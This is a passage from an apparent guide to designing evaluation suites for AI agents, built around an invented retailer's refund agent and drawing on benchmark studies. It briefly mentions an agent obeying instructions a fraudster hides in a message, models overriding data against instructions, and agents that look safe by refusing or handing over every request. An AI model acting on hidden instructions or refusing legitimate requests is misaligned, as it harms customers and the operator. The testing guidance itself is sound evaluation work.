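Testers can avoid leaked items by using ones that did not exist when the model was trained. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes LiveBench as adding problems every month from recent competitions and other new material. This works if the developer's stated cut-off date covers every stage of training and the new problems are not reworked versions of old ones. Even then, a lower score on newer problems does not by itself show that the model memorised the older ones, because this year's competition may have been harder than last year's.

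A fresh set is a collection of new items matched to the old ones in kind and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, GSM1k, which was built to match GSM8k, the arithmetic benchmark that Opoku and Banahene later used. Human writers looked at three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers disagreed. The team also dropped problems until the answers in the two sets were similar in size. Of the 2,108 problems drafted, 1,205 remained.

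Zhang and colleagues then checked the match in three ways:

- People tried to pick out the one new problem from a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder and perhaps slightly easier.
- Two older models that had not trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both sets. Both were poor at arithmetic, however, so they had little room to show a difference.

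Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The drop appeared across almost all sizes of the Phi and Mistral models, while the leading models of the time showed little or none. Even the affected models had real ability. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

Memorised test items probably explain only part of the drops. Models that gave the GSM8k text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose. One of the models with the largest drops gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models were trained on a few GSM8k problems but showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on very similar problems, or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8k scores. A fresh test set detects the combined effect of these causes but cannot separate them.

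More recent models do not necessarily show a gap between public and private items. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has public items and private ones that no model could plausibly have trained on. Across 47 model configurations, estimates of ability from the two sets were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.97. But GIM is new, so its public items have had much less time to spread than those of an old benchmark like GSM8k.

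### A worked example

Suppose the invented retailer is considering a model that scores 82% on 500 items from a public customer-service benchmark. Its staff write 500 fresh items of the same kind, and the model scores 74%. The standard error of this 8-point gap, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is √(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500), or about 2.6 points. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

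The fresh items might just be harder. To check, the retailer tests an older model, whose training ended before the benchmark came out, on both sets. It scores 60% on the public items and 57% on the fresh ones, and exposure cannot explain this 3-point gap. Subtracting it from the 8-point gap leaves 5 points that exposure might explain.

Chance error in each of the four scores adds to the uncertainty in the remaining 5 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that figure is about 4 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to 13 points. The retailer therefore can't tell from these scores whether exposure raised the score, and the effect could be large.

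The four scores are probably not fully independent, because both models answered the same items. If the models tend to fail on the same items, some of the chance error cancels, and an item-by-item calculation would give a smaller standard error. But the subtraction assumes the fresh items are harder by the same number of points for both models, which may be wrong when one model is much stronger. Opoku and Banahene deal with a similar problem by recalculating their result under several assumed sizes of mismatch.

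The retailer can choose a model without knowing what caused the gap. If the fresh items resemble its customers' requests, 74% is the better estimate of how the model will do, whether the extra 8 points came from leaked answers, practice on similar problems or easier questions.

### Useful knowledge and remembered answers

Some of what a model has memorised is useful in deployment. The refund agent benefits from having learned that two product names refer to the same kettle, or that a certain kettle model often leaks, but not from having learned the answer to a benchmark question. Memorisation can even improve performance on new cases. Feldman and Zhang estimated that about 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6.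 Many of them were unusual examples that helped the model recognise other unusual images.

The practical question for a company is whether the model's knowledge covers the company's own data. An ordinary fresh set may not answer it, because new questions about famous products still reward public knowledge. Yang and colleagues designed their data-cleaning study to separate familiarity with a benchmark from familiarity with the things it describes. They compared four versions of each table:

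- the original public table;
- a fresh table of real records from outside the benchmark, with the same kinds of errors;
- a copy of the original with invented names made from English words;
- a copy of the original with invented names made from meaningless syllables.

The two renamed copies kept the original rows, the positions of the errors, and all values that did not identify or locate something. The study tested eight language models on tables of hospitals, films and beers. In the hospital table, most errors were a letter or digit replaced by "x". The scores below are F1 scores for columns that identify or locate a hospital, such as its name, address and phone number. F1 combines the share of a model's edits that were right with the share of errors it repaired, and a perfect score is 1.

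| Model | Original | Fresh real records | Invented names, English words | Invented names, syllables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

All four commercial models did slightly better on fresh records than on the originals, so a standard fresh-set comparison would have given no reason for concern. But 33 of the 34 hospitals in the fresh table were also in the original, and scores fell sharply when the hospital names were unfamiliar.

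Part of this fall was unavoidable, because nobody can restore a missing digit in an invented hospital's phone number without another record to consult. The film table allows a fairer comparison. In 190 rows, three consecutive years, such as "2014 2015 2016", had replaced the release year, and the middle one was correct in 167 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right year for 91% of the real films. With invented titles, it was right 18% of the time when they were made from English words and 13% when they were made from syllables, and it mostly chose the first year. The three years were the same in every version of the table, so the model had apparently relied on its knowledge of the films instead of finding the pattern. The other three commercial models showed similar drops.

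The instructions did not say which year to choose, and better information can recover some of the loss. When Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20 corrected examples and marked where the errors were, its hospital scores rose to about 0.75 on both kinds of invented names, compared with 0.97 on the originals. System design also mattered. TabClean, which has the same model write a cleaning program for a whole table, scored at least 0.96 on every version of the hospital table because it could use repeated records of the same hospital. On the beer table, where the errors were in formatting, seven of the eight models did not do significantly worse with syllable names.

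Larger models were not necessarily better with unfamiliar data. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the score on the original hospital table rose from 0.22 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.55 for the 32-billion-parameter model, but on syllable names it stayed between 0.02 and 0.04.

Models can also replace a company's own records with public knowledge. Yang and colleagues assigned the wrong director to 57 well-known films, for example Stanley Kubrick to *Taken*, and treated the assigned name as the correct value for the task. When asked only to clean the table and leave correct values alone, the four commercial models replaced 68% to 100% of these names with the real director. That is reasonable for a film database if nobody has said which source to trust. But when the instructions gave the table priority over outside knowledge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still changed 12 of the 57 names and Qwen3.8-Max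 changed 23, while GPT-6.1-Sol changed none. The models changed cities much less often than directors.

Renaming reduces familiarity, but it also breaks links such as the one between a postcode and a state. The study used only English tables, mostly about US entities, ran the commercial models with reasoning off or set low, and did not include Claude or Gemini.

The invented retailer could apply the same idea by testing its agent on well-known brands and on its own-brand products, and reporting a pass rate for each. It could also include cases where its records contradict common knowledge. If most shops accept returns for 30 days and this one allows 14, a return request on day 20 would show whether the agent follows the retailer's policy or the more familiar rule.

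## Deciding what the suite must cover

The cases a suite needs depend on the decision its results will inform. Before a retailer first releases an AI agent that handles refunds, it needs to compare the agent with a fixed standard, such as how often trained staff get the same requests right. Before changing the model, it needs to compare the old and new agents on the same cases. Wider use, such as letting the agent pay larger refunds, is harder to evaluate because the retailer's records of the agent contain few or no requests of the new kind.

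### Writing down the claim

Suppose the invented retailer is deciding whether to replace the model in its refund agent. Its claim might read: "For refund requests made by chat, the agent with the new model decides correctly at least as often as the current agent, measured separately for routine, disputed and suspicious requests, and never pays before checking identity." The words "by chat" exclude telephone requests, so a good result would not justify using the agent on the phone. The word "separately" means the suite needs enough cases of each kind to judge the agent on that kind alone.

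NAAIMES likewise advises evaluators to decide on their purpose first, then define what they are measuring and acknowledge what they leave out. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, describes a four-stage method for building a custom assessment from an organisation's own objectives. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a written "validity case" for each consequential claim. The provider would supply evidence of what the system can do, and the deployer would justify applying that evidence locally. The paper also recommends setting the standard of evidence before testing where possible. For the retailer, that standard includes the pass rate it requires for release.

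### Data collected for another purpose

Organisations often start from the data they already have. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars to show how this can go wrong. Companies testing such cars on California's public roads have had to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by disengagements per mile can mislead, because they choose their own vehicles and routes. A company that tests on quiet roads may report fewer disengagements per mile than one with better software that tests in a city centre.

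The invented retailer could make the same mistake with complaints. Suppose it updates the agent at the end of December, and complaints about refunds fall from 200 that month to 150 in January. The agent may be no better, for any of the reasons that Lin and colleagues identify:

- Complaints measure annoyance, which is a different thing from wrong decisions. A customer who receives money they were not due will not complain.
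- The number of requests may have changed. If it fell from 40,000 to 30,000, the complaint rate is 0.5% in both months.
- The mix of requests may have changed. January could bring more unwanted gifts and fewer lost parcels.
- The retailer may have recorded complaints differently, for instance after moving the complaint form to a page that fewer customers find.

Correcting for one of these does not correct for the rest. A study of Waymo's cars compared their crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with a benchmark for human drivers. This accounted for mileage, but Lin and colleagues point out that the comparison still depends on matching the places and driving conditions.

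They also note that the operator of a system usually has the best data and a stake in the result. They would still include operators, because outsiders often cannot do the evaluation without them, but want operators to disclose their definitions and methods. Operators should also plan what to record before deployment. If the retailer never logs the results of identity checks, it may be unable to reconstruct them later for test cases. Lin and colleagues present their scheme as a conceptual proposal and leave open how well it transfers from cars to other systems.

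### Construct validity

"Decides correctly" in the retailer's claim is what psychologists call a construct, a quality that nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the construct it is meant to represent. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of qualities such as personality.

In *Measuring what Matters*, a review led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks, meaning whether they measure what they are supposed to. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected and assessed 445. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of the definitions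 were contested. Evidence of construct validity was offered for 53.4%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily accessible datasets. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These figures depend partly on judgement. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences. Even so, the weaknesses are common enough that a company should not copy a published benchmark's design without checking it.

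Test material chosen for convenience can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses easy numbers because students take it without calculators. A model's score on it therefore does not predict how the model will do with larger numbers. A retailer that exports only the tickets its staff closed within a day would have a similar problem, because hard disputes take longer and would be left out.

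Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a construct separately and controlling for abilities the test isn't meant to measure. For the refund agent, the parts might be the decision about the money, the identity check and the explanation to the customer. If the harness required a rigid data format that the live agent never uses, it would count some formatting errors as refund errors.

Further checks compare the suite with other measurements. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), tests of the same construct should broadly agree (convergent validity), and their agreement should distinguish that construct from others (discriminant validity). If the suite rates one version of the agent above another, refund specialists who read conversations from both should usually agree. If the scores instead track how polite the replies are, the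 suite is probably measuring politeness.

### Ways to fail and their costs

The retailer next lists the requests its claim covers and the ways the agent could mishandle them. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from a Singapore government agency, suggests listing a system's common uses, identifying the risks of each, and judging which risks are serious. CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and energy bills, followed these steps. It ranked inaccurate figures first, because its reports are worthless if clients and auditors cannot trust them. It also listed leaks of client data and attempts to trick the software into reporting zero emissions.

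A ready-made list of failures helps people think beyond the ones they have already seen. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, describe fifteen failures in five groups. To take one failure from each group, a refund agent could invent a policy, draw the wrong conclusion from the right facts, obey an instruction that a fraudster hides in a message, forget during a long chat that the identity check failed, or treat the same request differently on different days. The list also helps evaluators decide how to test, since they need deliberately hostile inputs to check for the hidden-instruction failure and repeated runs to detect inconsistency.

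Badagi and colleagues accept that no such list can be complete. They and IMDA therefore also recommend red teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the system misbehave.

The harm from a failure includes more than the money lost. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* says assessors should consider how severe errors are, who bears them and whether anyone can reverse them. The retailer can correct a wrongly refused refund when the customer complains, but may never recover money paid to a fraudster. If wrongful refusals fall mostly on customers who write in a second language, the plan needs a separate row for those customers, because an average would hide the problem. IMDA adds factors that make harm more likely, including a lack of human oversight and more output than people can review.

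Badagi and colleagues recommend mandatory gates for failures that good results elsewhere cannot offset. In the retailer's claim, paying before an identity check is one such failure.

### The coverage table

A coverage table turns these lists into a plan for collecting cases. Each row is a kind of case, and the columns give its frequency, the severity of failure, the source of the cases (experts, or "live" records of the retailer's own requests) and how many to collect. This is the invented retailer's table, with assumed costs:

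| Kind of request | Frequency per month | Severity (typical cost of a failure) | Source | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 36,000 (90%) | Low ($10) | Live | 100 |
| Disputed | 3,600 (9%) | Medium ($60) | Live and expert | 100 |
| Signs of fraud | 400 (1%) | High ($500) | Mostly expert | 100 |

The records contain plenty of routine cases, but they identify only the frauds that somebody noticed. A suite built only from those frauds would mostly test the agent on tricks the retailer can already spot, so most fraud cases come from experts.

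Fraud makes up 1% of the requests and a third of the suite. If the retailer had drawn 300 requests in proportion to traffic, it would expect 270 routine cases, 27 disputed ones and 3 with signs of fraud. An agent that mishandles half of all suspicious requests would have a one-in-eight chance of passing all three. On the suite's 100 suspicious requests, it would probably fail about 50.

The costs also justify the extra fraud cases. If the agent failed on 5% of each kind of request, the failures would cost $18,000 a month for routine requests, $10,800 for disputed ones and $10,000 for suspicious ones. Suspicious requests are the rarest, but they would account for about a quarter of the total, or more if the agent failed on them more often, which seems likely.

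The retailer should also check the 300 cases against its list of failures. For example, if no case contains a hidden instruction, the suite provides no evidence about that risk, however many fraud cases it has.

### Sampling by frequency or by value

Over-representing fraud leaves room for fewer routine cases, so the suite is more likely to miss uncommon faults in routine requests. Suppose a fault affects one in every hundred routine requests, or 360 customers a month. A random sample of 100 routine cases has a 37% chance of containing none of the affected requests, compared with 7% for a sample of 270. Sampling by frequency also depends less on anyone's opinion about which requests matter, and its overall pass rate directly estimates how often the agent succeeds in live use. With equal numbers of each kind, the retailer has to weight the results to match real traffic before quoting an overall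 pass rate.

Designers of public benchmarks face a similar choice in selecting work to cover. *GDPval* (2025) selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each, it took the five occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on computers, which gave 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Total pay depends on both the number of workers and what each earns, so this rule combines frequency with value.

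Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose domains by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and many tasks do not justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 domains where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and law. They chose to leave out government and real estate. The best model scored only 12% when GDPx came out in November 2026, which leaves plenty of room to tell future models apart.

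That is a good reason to choose by value when tracking the strongest models. But the choice depends on the designers' forecast of where AI will matter, and an estate agent would learn little from the scores. GDPval's rule suits someone who wants an overview of office work across the economy.

A company can combine the two approaches because it knows its own traffic. The invented retailer uses risk to decide how many cases of each kind to include, then draws the live cases within each kind at random. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and Bean and colleagues recommend it alongside simple random sampling. Random selection keeps staff from picking only the interesting routine requests.

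### Cases where the action is wrong

A suite needs both cases where an action is right and cases where it is wrong. If all 100 fraud cases were real frauds, an agent that refused every suspicious request would get a perfect score, and the retailer wouldn't learn that it was refusing honest customers until they complained.

Anthropic's tests for web search in its Claude app had to check that the model searched when it needed current information and did not search when it already knew the answer. If the tests had covered only questions that called for a search, improving the score could have produced a model that searched for almost everything. The team therefore included questions that need a search, such as those about the weather, and questions that do not, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right still took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

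The retailer can split each row of its coverage table in half:

| Kind of request | Paying is right (50 cases each) | Paying is wrong (50 cases each) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | The customer returns an unopened parcel one day before the deadline | The customer returns it one day after the deadline |
| Disputed | The courier's photograph shows the wrong door | The photograph shows the customer handing over proof of identity and taking the parcel |
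| Signs of fraud | A customer with five recent refunds sends a genuine photograph of a cracked kettle | The customer sends a photograph that another account has already used |

An agent that always pays, or one that never pays, now scores 50% on the decision. The two routine cases differ in a single fact, so an agent that gets both right has probably taken the deadline into account. In some cases the right action is to pass the request to staff. The suite should then count needless handovers in other cases as failures, or an agent could look safe by handing over everything.

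An even split does not match real traffic, where most routine requests deserve a refund. The retailer should therefore report wrongful payments and wrongful refusals separately, especially because they cost different amounts.

### Testing components and the whole system

All 300 cases test the complete agent, because that is what the retailer's claim is about. Parts that work well separately can still fail when combined. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers a project that matched 17 organisations deploying AI with 16 testing firms. It observes that connecting a model to existing data and systems creates more places where something can go wrong. The refund agent's policy search might find the right page and its model might read policies accurately, but the agent could still fail if the software between them cuts the page off before the relevant exception.

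Component tests help find the cause of a failure. IMDA describes testing a component by itself, or removing it and observing how the whole system's results change. In the example above, the policy search and the model would each pass alone, so the engineers would check the connection between them.

Separate tests of components can also reveal faults when the agent's results are correct. If the policy search sometimes returns last year's policy, the agent will still decide correctly whenever the old and new rules agree, and the suite may contain few cases where they differ. A separate test of the search, with the correct page listed for each question, would expose the fault directly. IMDA considers such tests particularly valuable where errors have serious consequences.

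IMDA tests the whole system first and then examines the components, particularly when results are poor. Badagi and colleagues start with the components, because faults take less effort to find and fix there. They differ partly because IMDA's guide is mainly for finished applications about to go live. During development, the retailer can run cheap checks on the refund tool and policy search after every change, many of them without calling a language model. Before replacing the model, the retailer needs to test the complete agent, even if every component has passed.

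## Having experts write and check cases

Experts such as fraud investigators and refund specialists have to write most of the invented retailer's fraud cases and some of its disputed ones. They know of situations missing from the records and exceptions missing from the written policy. But experts can disagree about the same answer, and the cases they write tend to be tidier than real requests.

### From a real dispute to a finished case

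The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose people who do the work now. A manager who last decided a refund three years ago may apply rules that have since changed.
2. Brief them. Each expert needs the claim the suite must support, the rows of the coverage table to fill, a list of what the agent can see and do, and a finished example. A few practice cases will show who has misunderstood.
3. Ask each expert to start from a request they handled recently. They should keep the customer's wording where possible and change names and other identifying details.
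4. Have the expert write the reference answer and the criteria for success.
5. Give a second expert only the input and the context, and have them solve the case without seeing the reference answer.
6. Have both experts mark the same few answers as pass or fail, without conferring. These should include the reference answer, the second expert's answer and at least one flawed answer, perhaps from a trial run of the agent.
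7. Compare the answers and verdicts. If they differ, rewrite the case and try it on a third expert, or discard it.

Published projects follow much of this. *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, used writers with at least four years' experience in their occupations and 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases. Its largest team of physicians first trained on clinical guidelines and wrote pilot cases. Colleagues in the same specialty then reviewed the work, and the team excluded any case that still had problems after three rounds of revision.

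Steps 5 to 7 apply Anthropic's standard that two experts should independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. Independence matters because an expert who has seen a colleague's answer may go along with it. Anthropic also asks whether the experts could pass the case themselves. If not, the case needs more work.

Everything a grader checks should be clear from the case. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of computer tasks, found tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it. If the tests looked for the script in one particular place, an agent could fail even if its script was correct. A refund case would have the same fault if a criterion required the agent to quote a policy clause number that its instructions didn't ask for. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a case on every one of many runs, the case is more likely to be broken than the model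 is to be incapable.

Suppose a specialist at the invented retailer writes up a dispute over a $120 coffee grinder. The customer says it never came, but the courier has a neighbour's signature. The specialist's reference answer is to pay the refund, because the customer did not receive the parcel. A second specialist, who has not seen that answer, refuses the refund because the policy treats a signed delivery as complete. Both have read the policy carefully, but it does not mention neighbours.

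The head of refunds decides that a neighbour's signature counts only if the customer named that neighbour when ordering. The retailer adds this rule to the policy its staff and agent use, and the writer notes in the order record that the customer named nobody. A third specialist then solves the revised case and pays the refund. The exercise also exposed a gap in the policy, which staff may have been filling in different ways.

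### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The retailer can also measure how often its experts agree. Suppose two of them independently mark the same 100 answers:

| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A passes | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Expert A fails | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

They agree on 85% of the answers. But each expert passes most answers, so they would often agree even if they marked at random. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

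kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Expert A passes 78% of the answers and expert B passes 77%. By chance, both would pass 0.78 × 0.77 = 0.601 of them and both would fail 0.22 × 0.23 = 0.051, so chance agreement is about 0.651. The experts' observed agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651), or about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

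The experts agree less about failures than their 85% overall agreement would imply. Thirty answers got a fail from at least one expert, but only 15 got a fail from both. The two experts' failure rates are almost the same, at 22% and 23%, but an engineer fixing the failures would get a rather different list from each.

Kappa also depends on how common passes are. If the experts had each passed about half the answers and still agreed on 85%, kappa would be about 0.70. The retailer should therefore report the four counts along with kappa. With only 100 answers, a 95% interval around 0.57 runs from roughly 0.37 to 0.77.

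No single kappa threshold suits every purpose. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. In those trials, a kappa of 0.60 to 0.79 counted as very good and anything below 0.20 as unacceptable. Clinicians diagnosing major depression reached only 0.28, even with written criteria to follow.

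### How three benchmarks used experts

GDPval, HealthBench and JobBench all rely on professional knowledge, but they used their experts in different ways.

| | GDPval | HealthBench | JobBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | 262 physicians | Professionals from the platforms Prolific and Upwork |
| Cases | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 5,000 health conversations | 130 tasks in 35 occupations |
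| Origin of the cases | Experts' own work | Mostly language models | Experts' sketches, expanded with AI |
| Checks on cases | At least three human reviews, five on average | Filtering for quality | Automated audit, human review and trial runs |
| Criteria | None: graders compare whole pieces of work | 48,562, with a median of 11 per conversation | 4,631, or 35.6 per task on average |
| Agreement measured | 71% between human graders | Physicians unanimous on 77.5% of the items they marked | Scores from two judge models within 0.7 points |

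OpenAI used physicians mainly for the criteria in HealthBench, which it published in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the physicians have practised in 60 countries, and that the conversations came from language models and from people trying to make models fail.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) started from a survey of which duties workers would like to hand over to AI. For each task, experts sketched a scenario, the work to produce and the standards to apply. AI tools helped expand these sketches into instructions, files and criteria. The tasks then went through an automated audit, review by the experts and trial runs with several agents, after which 71% remained.

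The agreement figures in the table are not directly comparable. GDPval's graders judged which of several pieces of work was better, often on style and layout as well as accuracy. When other experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's work ahead.

HealthBench's physicians had the narrower job of deciding whether an answer met a single criterion. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. They actually agreed 77.5% of the time, which gives a kappa of only about 0.36. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared each physician with the others who had marked the same item. The physicians scored 0.672 out of 1 on macro F1, which counts the rarer verdict as heavily as the common one.

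JobBench's figure compares the total scores that two judge models gave to the same agents. Totals can match even when the judges disagree about individual criteria, and a match between models does not show that professionals would agree with either.

Newer medical benchmarks involve physicians more closely in each case. HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, consists of 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and AI models (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, *MDIA*, 2026). At least three physicians judged every case, in three phases of review (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026).

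*PhysicianBench* (2026) has 100 tasks in which an agent works with patients' electronic records. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks over several rounds. They saw the text before and after each proposed change, then approved or rejected the change and gave a reason. *InclusionMed* (November 2026) counts a PhysicianBench task as a success only if the agent passes all of its checkpoints. The 100 tasks have 670 checkpoints in total.

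The model scores in such papers go out of date quickly. When GDPval came out in October 2025, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's on 47.6% of tasks. Li and colleagues quote 83.0% for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. A company can still learn from how GDPval's experts wrote and reviewed its cases.

### When good experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree because the case is faulty. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement in 60,896 physician verdicts from HealthBench. Physicians split on 28.0% of the items where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty hardly changed the rate, at 13.4%. Apparently, physicians could agree on whether an answer handled an open medical question well, as long as they had the facts.

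Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest physician would not have helped much. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas did not test whether supplying the missing facts would make physicians agree more.

It still makes sense to check for a missing fact first, because this takes little effort and may fix the case. If the experts disagree about what a rule means, as with the neighbour's signature, whoever owns the rule should decide and write the decision down. Sometimes both answers are acceptable, as when one specialist offers a replacement kettle, another offers a refund, and the policy allows either. The criteria can then accept both, while still requiring the identity check and forbidding two payments.

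Experts will still disagree on a few cases. The retailer can keep these outside its main pass rate, record each expert's verdict and report the results separately. This lets it distinguish an answer that every expert rejects from one that some would defend. A majority vote hides that difference, and it cannot settle a disagreement between two experts. About 94% of the HealthBench items had exactly two physicians.

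Discarding every contested case would make the suite easier than the agent's real work. The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Some of that pattern follows from how pass rates are calculated, since a unanimous item always has a pass rate of 0% or 100%. But discarding contested cases from a refund suite would probably remove many of the disputed deliveries, where the retailer most needs to know how its agent behaves.

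An expert may also disagree with their own earlier verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked twice at the same breast biopsies. For a borderline diagnosis called atypia, they repeated their first verdict only 53% of the time. Asking each expert to re-mark a few answers some weeks later would show how much of the retailer's disagreement comes from experts being inconsistent with themselves.

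### Failures that experts do not expect

Experts write criteria for the mistakes they can imagine, which are often the mistakes people make, but AI systems also fail in other ways. In GDPval, Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file and did not supply it, and more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. An accountant writing criteria for a report probably wouldn't think of either fault. GDPval's graders noticed them because they looked at the whole piece of work, but a list of criteria written in advance could have missed them.

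The retailer's specialists would probably test for a forged receipt but might not think to test for an agent that issues the same refund twice because the payment tool responded slowly. Reading transcripts from trial runs before settling the criteria would catch some of these failures. Cases taken from live requests can reveal others.

Experts can also set a higher standard than they meet themselves. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of their cases, and a separate group marked the answers. On average, the answers met 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30. HealthBench Professional uses a different scoring method, but physicians' answers still earned only 43.7% of the available points.

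The physicians may have been brief because they left out what seemed obvious, and most of those in Zheng and colleagues' exercise were still residents (doctors in training). But some of the criteria may be unnecessary. The retailer can check by grading the second expert's answer from step 5 against the full rubric. If good specialists regularly miss a criterion, the writer should either delete it or add an explicit request for it to the case.

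### Requests that are too clean

People who write test cases tend to include everything needed to solve them. A specialist might write, "I would like to return order 5512, a kettle that arrived cracked on 3 May. I paid by gift card." A customer might write, "kettle broken, want my money back." The agent then has to find out which order it was and how the customer paid.

GDPval's prompts give the full context. To test how much this matters, GDPval cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

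*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval with two other benchmarks of professional work. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. Bankers, consultants and lawyers devised the tasks in APEX-Agents, and its developers added duplicate and irrelevant files to imitate a real office. Brand and Burnham think that using actual projects makes the Remote Labor Index more realistic, and they cannot say how realistic the added files make APEX-Agents. In all three benchmarks, the system gets one set of instructions and no chance to discuss them.

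A vague request can still meet Anthropic's standard, which applies to the verdict rather than the wording of the request. Two specialists can agree that an agent should respond to "kettle broken, want my money back" by asking for the order number, and fail an agent that guesses. The writer should keep the request as vague as the customer made it and put the facts that the simulated customer can reveal in a separate note.

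Conversations also become less realistic if the harness drops part of them. In HealthBench Professional, 22% of the cases include a follow-up message, such as a request for a table of the foods allowed in a diet discussed earlier. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that a standard harness passed only the last message to the system. Restoring the rest of the conversation raised their system's score by about 5 or 6 points, depending on the judge model.

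### Making cases harder

Benchmark developers often revise or select cases for difficulty so that the benchmark will still separate strong models in a year. For APEX-Agents, this included using language models to make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far these revisions made the tasks unrepresentative of actual work. They do not show that this happened, but it is a risk. For example, a lawyer might see three conflicting amendments in one contract out of fifty, while a benchmark revised for difficulty could include them in every second task.

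Selecting cases has a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from three models and excluded the cases on which those answers together met more than half of the criteria. Low scores on the remaining cases result partly from this filter, so they do not show how often a model would give a poor answer in a clinic.

Filtering can also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose two agents each pass 80 of 100 draft refund cases but have no failures in common. If the retailer keeps only the 20 cases that the first agent failed, the first agent scores 0% and the second 100%.

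Li and colleagues filtered in the opposite direction. They kept a JobBench task only if their trial runs, taken together, met more than 90% of its criteria. This helps show that the tasks are possible, but it removes any that were beyond all the agents they tried, including tasks a good professional could do.

The invented retailer needs hard cases for improving its agent and representative cases for deciding whether to release it. The retailer can mark each case "as it happened" or "made harder" and report results for the two groups separately.

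### What expert cases cost

A medical case for ClinConsensus took one physician about 8 to 16 hours to write and another 2 to 4 hours to check. Zheng and colleagues put the total cost at roughly 1.6 million yuan. That would be only about 40 to 46 yuan per reported hour, so a company elsewhere should budget from the hours and its own wages. Grading can be expensive too. In the part of GDPval that OpenAI made public, an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess one piece of work, at a cost of about $86.

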